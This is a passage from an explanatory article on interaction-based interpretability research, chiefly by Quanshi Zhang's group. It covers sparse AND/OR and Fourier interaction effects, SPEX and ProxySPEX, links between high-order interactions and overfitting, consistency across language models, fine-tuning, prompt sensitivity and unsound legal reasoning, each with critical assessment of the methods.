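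AND and OR interactions can replace each other. Chen and colleagues give an example with five variables that one can write either as three AND interactions and one OR interaction, or as six AND interactions. Choosing the sparsest version selects the first, but in a real network many combinations may be almost equally sparse. To address this, they fitted several networks together and favoured the interactions that the networks shared.

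The effects of large sets are also more sensitive to noise. Chen and colleagues proved that if each output contains random noise with variance σ², the noise in an effect of order k has variance 2ᵏσ². For a set of ten variables, that is 1,024 times the variance in a single output. They added a small error term to absorb some of the noise, but an explanation that relies on a high-order effect still deserves less confidence than one that relies on a pair.

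Zhang, Ren and Lou accept that AND and OR interactions are not the only way to represent what a network does, and they describe their method as projecting the network's behaviour onto a particular set of patterns. On this view, finding the interaction {never, fails} shows that the output changes as if the network combined the two words, but it does not identify a component inside the network that combines them.

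### The cost of longer inputs

An exact calculation requires running the network on every masked version of the input. That takes 1,024 runs for ten variables, about a million for twenty and about a billion for thirty. When Zhang and colleagues tested their two conditions on image networks, they had to merge the 25 blocks into 13 variables, which reduced the number of masked versions per photograph from over 33 million to 8,192.

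*Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) offers two replies. Researchers can use whole phrases or sentences as variables, which is often enough if they want to know how the strong effects are distributed rather than list every one. They can also use algorithms that exploit sparsity. The first option reduces the computation by making the explanation coarser. The second assumes sparsity, which Zhang's group wants to establish, but it also provides a way to test for it on longer inputs.

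Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, developed such algorithms independently. In *Learning to Understand*, Kang (2024) showed that, under certain assumptions, the number of runs needed can grow in proportion to Kn instead of 2ⁿ if only K of the AND effects are nonzero. In practice the algorithm failed because AND effects amplified the noise in the outputs, a weakness Chen and colleagues also described.

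For SPEX, Kang and colleagues therefore replaced AND effects with Fourier effects. The Fourier effect of a set measures how much the output depends on whether the number of visible variables in the set is odd or even. Small errors in the outputs cause only small errors in the Fourier effects. SPEX chooses its masks according to an error-correcting code, then identifies the sets with large effects much as a receiver decodes a message damaged by noise.

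SPEX can handle about 1,000 variables. In tests on film reviews and two collections of reading questions, it predicted language models' outputs up to 20% more accurately than methods that score each variable separately. For one question about a text of 128 sentences, the strongest three-sentence interaction was between exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer. Kang and colleagues warn that SPEX can fail if the effects are not sparse, so its success on these texts is evidence of sparsity well beyond ten variables.

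SPEX was also used to study a mistake by GPT-4o mini on a changed version of the trolley problem. In this version, the trolley is moving away from the people on the track, and the model answered wrongly 92.1% of the time. SPEX found that the two occurrences of "trolley", together with "pulling" and "lever", had a strong combined effect towards the wrong answer. These words are typical of the original puzzle, which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version.

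SPEX still needs about 20,000 runs for 100 variables. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs roughly a tenth as many. Butler and colleagues noticed that when a large set of variables has a strong effect, the subsets with one variable removed usually do too. In their tests on film reviews and image captions, this was true of more than 80% of those subsets. ProxySPEX runs the language model on randomly masked inputs, trains a collection of decision trees to imitate its outputs, and extracts the effects from the trees. Decision trees suit this pattern because they add one variable at a time. In simulations, they did worse when a large set mattered but its subsets didn't.

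About 200 Fourier effects were enough to match the accuracy of the full set from the trees, both for reviews of 256 to 512 words and for captioned images. But 200 Fourier effects are not equivalent to 200 AND effects, because a single Fourier effect on five variables can correspond to as many as 32 AND effects, and vice versa. Butler and colleagues give formulas for converting their results into either AND or OR effects. Their findings support the view that a modest number of small sets largely determines how the output responds to masking, but give no particular reason to prefer AND and OR for describing those sets.

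## Overfitting, language models and Zhang's view of interpretability

If a network's output is a sum of interaction effects, researchers can check separately whether each effect holds for new data. Zhang's group uses this idea to study overfitting. According to the group, interactions between a few variables mostly carry over to new data, while interactions between many variables more often reflect chance patterns in the training set. The group later applied the same measurements to language models.

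### Which interactions generalise

Zhang, Ren and Lou tested this on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 categories. They split its training images into halves and trained one VGG-16 on each, treating the second half as new data. They counted an interaction in the first network as generalisable if it was also salient in the second network and had the same sign there.

More than 70% of the first-order effect passed this test, compared with 32.75% of the sixth-order effect. The pass rate was 42.7% for positive effects and 31.6% for negative ones. These networks had been trained for 256 epochs, or passes through the training images. After eight epochs, most of the effect was first or second order, and it already generalised well.

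The test favours small sets to some extent. Ten input variables form ten sets of one variable but 210 sets of six, so two networks are more likely to agree on a single variable by chance. The greater noise in large sets can also push a real interaction among six variables below the threshold in one of the networks. Both halves of the data come from Tiny-ImageNet, so an accidental pattern that runs through the whole collection would count as generalisable.

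### Two phases of training

Zhang, Ren and Lou also tracked the interactions in a VGG-16 during training, using 200 images from outside the training set. At first, low-order interactions grew stronger while medium- and high-order ones weakened. Later, as the network overfitted, the medium- and high-order interactions strengthened again.

In *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had reported the same two phases in several image classifiers, in BERT models that judge the sentiment of a sentence, and in a network for three-dimensional shapes. Before training, when the weights are random, interactions of medium order dominate. The second phase began at about the time the gap between test loss and training loss started to widen.

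Qihan Ren and colleagues also proposed a mathematical explanation. They treat learning as a regression problem where the network adjusts the size of each interaction to match the outputs of the finished network. Random noise disturbs this process, with variance 2ᵏσ² for an interaction of order k, and the noise level σ² falls as training proceeds. When noise is high, the best solution keeps the effects of large sets small because they are the least reliable. As the noise falls, the solution approaches the interactions of the finished network.

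In a simplified case with only one interaction, the best size for the interaction is its final size divided by 1 + 4ᵏσ². If σ² is 0.01, a first-order interaction has 96% of its final size and a fifth-order one only 9%. If σ² falls to 0.0001, the fifth-order interaction reaches 91%. The full calculation also accounts for overlaps between interactions.

The theory makes some strong assumptions. It takes the finished network's interactions as given, including the overfitted ones, so it can't predict what a network will eventually learn. It also assumes that noise is independent across interactions. To compare the theory with real networks, the researchers chose the σ² that gave the closest match at each epoch. The match was good, but this is weaker evidence than a successful forecast. For the first phase, they say only that the random initial interactions give way to the solution under heavy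 noise. The formula does not describe the steps in between.

Zhang, Ren and Lou describe an association between higher-order interactions and overfitting. The two increase together, but this does not show that one causes the other. Some tasks may also require higher-order interactions, in which a network combines many variables.

*The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a causal test. In this paper, "order" means the number of other variables visible around a pair. It found that networks represent the interaction between two variables strongly when few or nearly all of the others are visible, but weakly when about half are, because the many possible half-visible contexts give inconsistent training signals. Networks trained to rely on small contexts generalised better and were harder to fool, but fitted the training data less well.

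### Interactions shared between inputs and models

Zhang, Ren and Lou also counted how often the same interactions recur in different inputs. They used the PointNet and the motorbikes from their sparsity tests, and a ResNet-50 that detects eyeglasses in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. For the ResNet-50, they used 50 portraits and treated nine parts of the face as the variables. For each network, they put the 100 most frequent salient interactions into a "dictionary". On average, these dictionaries covered 83.0% of the salient interactions in a portrait and 68.7% of those in a motorbike.

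This is far more than expected by chance, since 100 is only about a tenth of the possible interactions. But people had marked the same parts in every example, so a set such as nose and mouth meant the same thing each time. Patches of ordinary photographs do not correspond in this way. Zhang, Ren and Lou also do not describe checking the dictionary on separate examples, so its coverage of new faces may be lower.

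In June 2026, Siyu Lou, Zhang and two others compared language models in *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*. The models included several generations of Qwen and LLaMA, the older BERT-Large, RoBERTa-Large and Falcon-7B, and newer models such as Phi-4 and Gemma-3-12B. The texts came from a set of financial tasks and from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For each pair of models, the researchers chose a next token (a word or part of a word) that both ranked highly after the same text, then extracted the interactions between ten words of the text. They counted an interaction as shared if it appeared in both models with the same sign.

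The models had 2 to 22 shared interactions per prediction and 58 to 78 unshared ones. The shared ones tended to involve fewer words and have larger effects, and most raised the score of the chosen token. The positive and negative effects of the unshared ones largely cancelled out.

To measure how similar two models are, Lou and colleagues added up the shared effects and the non-shared effects separately. They then calculated

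κ = |shared total| / (|shared total| + |non-shared total|)

and averaged it over the texts. Among the more advanced models, κ ranged from 60.99% to 77.46%, even for models from different families. It was lower for BERT-Large, RoBERTa-Large and Falcon-7B.

Two models can have a high κ without sharing most of their interactions. Suppose the shared effects are all positive and add up to 2, while the non-shared effects are +5 and −4. Then κ is 67%, although the non-shared effects make up 9 of the 11 units of total effect. The method may also increase the overlap. The researchers chose tokens to which both models assigned a high probability, and their fitting procedure, taken from the 2024 work by Lu Chen and colleagues, favours interactions that several networks share.

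Lou and colleagues leave open why the models agree. The models may have learned from similar texts, or capable models may independently find the same few good ways to predict a word. Some of the models are also related; DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B, for example, is a retrained LLaMA. The study did not include closed or very large models, and it examined single tokens rather than long answers.

### Fine-tuning and changes to the prompt

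Developers often adapt a language model to a task through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains it further on example answers. Researchers disagree about how much this helps. In *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tracked interactions during fine-tuning to find out why. Junpeng Zhang is the first author and Quanshi Zhang the corresponding author. The team fine-tuned seven combinations of model and dataset, using Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 3 to 8 billion weights and data on emotions, law and general instructions.

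Most of the benefit came in roughly the first 1,000 training steps, when the models lost many high-order interactions whose positive and negative effects had almost cancelled out. The remaining interactions were mostly low-order. Further training added many new high-order interactions that again largely cancelled out, while the gap between training and test loss widened. The researchers also predicted the answers from one group of interactions at a time. Test loss was lower for the interactions that remained after fine-tuning than for those that disappeared or those that emerged late.

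Junpeng Zhang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly removes noise and rarely adds reliable interactions, and that developers could monitor interactions to decide when to stop. However, most of the models were "Instruct" or "Chat" versions, which had already been fine-tuned and may have had less left to learn. The researchers also count an interaction as generalisable if a different language model has it too. By this standard, a useful legal distinction that only the fine-tuned model had learned would count as noise.

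A group at Tongji University has used interactions to study why small changes to a prompt can alter a model's answer. Zhang is not an author of this work, but Wen Shen, who led it, has often published with him. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 50 open models multiple-choice questions and altered the prompts, for example by replacing "Answers" with "ANSWERS". In a question about which animal does not lay eggs, the joint effect of "lay" and "eggs" fell only from 0.62 to 0.61, while that of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06.

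In the case studies, 60% to 80% of the salient interactions changed sign or changed substantially in size even when the answer stayed the same. High-order interactions were the least stable. Larger models, fine-tuned models and models given worked examples in the prompt were less sensitive to the changes. Models that use all their weights for every input were less sensitive than "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of them. In all four cases, the improvement was mainly in low-order interactions.

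Some of the instability may come from the measurement, because two runs of the fitting step can select different interactions for the same model and text. Measuring how much the interactions vary when the prompt stays the same would show how much of the change is due to the prompt.

### Correct answers for the wrong reasons

Zhang's group argues that a correct output does not show that a model reached it soundly. *Can LLMs Reason Soundly in Law?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study of legal judgments made by language models, is the group's main example. It first appeared in 2024 as *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment*. The study covers two general language models, Qwen2.5-14B and a distilled DeepSeek-R1, and two legal ones, SaulLM-7B and BAI-Law-13B.

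For each task, the researchers took 100 cases from English or Chinese legal datasets. Two senior legal experts chose ten phrases in each case, and a group of 16 experts and volunteers labelled each phrase relevant, irrelevant or forbidden. Forbidden phrases are misleading, such as a description of what somebody other than the defendant did. An AND interaction counted as reliable if it included at least one relevant phrase and no forbidden ones. For OR interactions, the researchers divided the effect equally among the phrases and counted only the relevant phrases' share as reliable.

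By this measure, more than half of the interactions were unreliable, even though the judgments looked correct. In one case, Andy chases Charlie with an axe and bites him, causing a slight injury. Bob then kills Charlie with a shovel. SaulLM correctly gave "Assault" as the judgment for Andy. The phrases "slightly injured" and "bit" raised the score for this answer by 0.47 and 0.33, but "with a shovel" raised it by 0.93 and "death" lowered it by 1.04. Only 41.5% of the total effect was reliable, compared with 44.5% for BAI-Law.

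These percentages may overstate the problem, because an interaction measures what happens when other phrases are masked. For example, "with a shovel" might raise the score by 0.93 when it is the only visible phrase, but have no influence once "bit" is also visible. The AND interactions would then be +0.93 for the shovel alone and −0.93 for the two phrases together. Both would count as unreliable because they contain a forbidden phrase, although the shovel would not affect the judgment when the whole case is visible. Effects that cancel out, as these do, are therefore not always noise. In the legal study, about 60% or more of the total effect cancelled out.

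Changing one phrase in the complete text gives more direct evidence. In a robbery case, SaulLM output "Robbery" when the victim was a judge, a lawyer or a policeman, but not when the victim was a programmer or a volunteer. For the volunteer, it output "Not mentioned". The victim's occupation should make no difference, so the error is visible without calculating interactions. The interactions help locate its source, since those that included the occupation changed along with the answer.

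Chen and colleagues also found that low-order interactions dominated, and concluded that this casts doubt on language models' ability to reason in long chains. The experiment does not support such a broad conclusion, because they explained the score of a judgment given the text of the case and did not test whether a model can work through a problem in many written steps.

### Correcting a network's logic

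Zhang, Ren and Lou propose "communicative learning", in which people would inspect a network's interactions and adjust them directly. Ordinary training corrects a network only through its outputs. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* contrasts people, who can discover faulty reasoning by explaining it to each other, with language models, which have no established way to compare their internal logic.

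Yuan and Zhu (2023) had already used the term differently in *Communicative Learning*, for a framework in which a teacher and a student each estimate what the other knows and use that estimate to choose what to communicate. The second author is Song-Chun Zhu, Zhang's former supervisor.

Zhang's version is still a proposal. Deng and colleagues showed that training can strengthen or weaken whole classes of interactions, but correcting the shovel's influence in Andy's case would require a much more precise change. No single weight contains that interaction, and training the network to remove it could alter others.

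These papers warn about unfair or unreliable judgments in areas such as law, but do not state Zhang's views on wider AI risk or on governance.

### Interactions, neurons and circuits

Many researchers instead work in mechanistic interpretability, which studies a network's neurons (its individual units) and circuits (groups of connected components that carry out a task together). Zhang, Ren and Lou say that interactions belong to the entire network rather than to specific neurons. They also argue that interactions may be more fundamental because they transfer between inputs and models in a way that individual neurons do not.

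Studying a network's components can show how it combines information. In 2020, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues described a neuron in an image classifier that detects cars. Its connections to the previous layer show that it responds to windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part. An AND interaction between windows and wheels would not show where the network combines them.

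Researchers can also test a circuit by changing its components. Kevin Wang and colleagues, whom Zhang, Ren and Lou cite, studied how the language model GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They traced the answer "Mary" mainly to 26 attention heads, components that move information between words. They tested this explanation by replacing the heads' activity and measuring the effect on the output. This kind of work shows which parts of the network to change, information that communicative learning would also need.

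Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, like the filters that Zhang studied at UCLA. Olah and colleagues saw this in the same image classifier, where the layer after the car detector spread information about cars over neurons that mainly detected dogs. Partly for this reason, many researchers now look at patterns of activity across many neurons rather than at single neurons.

The argument about transfer is also less clear than it seems, because some kinds of neuron recur across networks. Olah and colleagues found curve-detecting neurons in several image networks with different designs. Interactions are still easier to compare, because they are defined only in terms of the inputs, and two networks can receive the same inputs. To compare neurons, a researcher must first work out which neuron in one network corresponds to which in the other.
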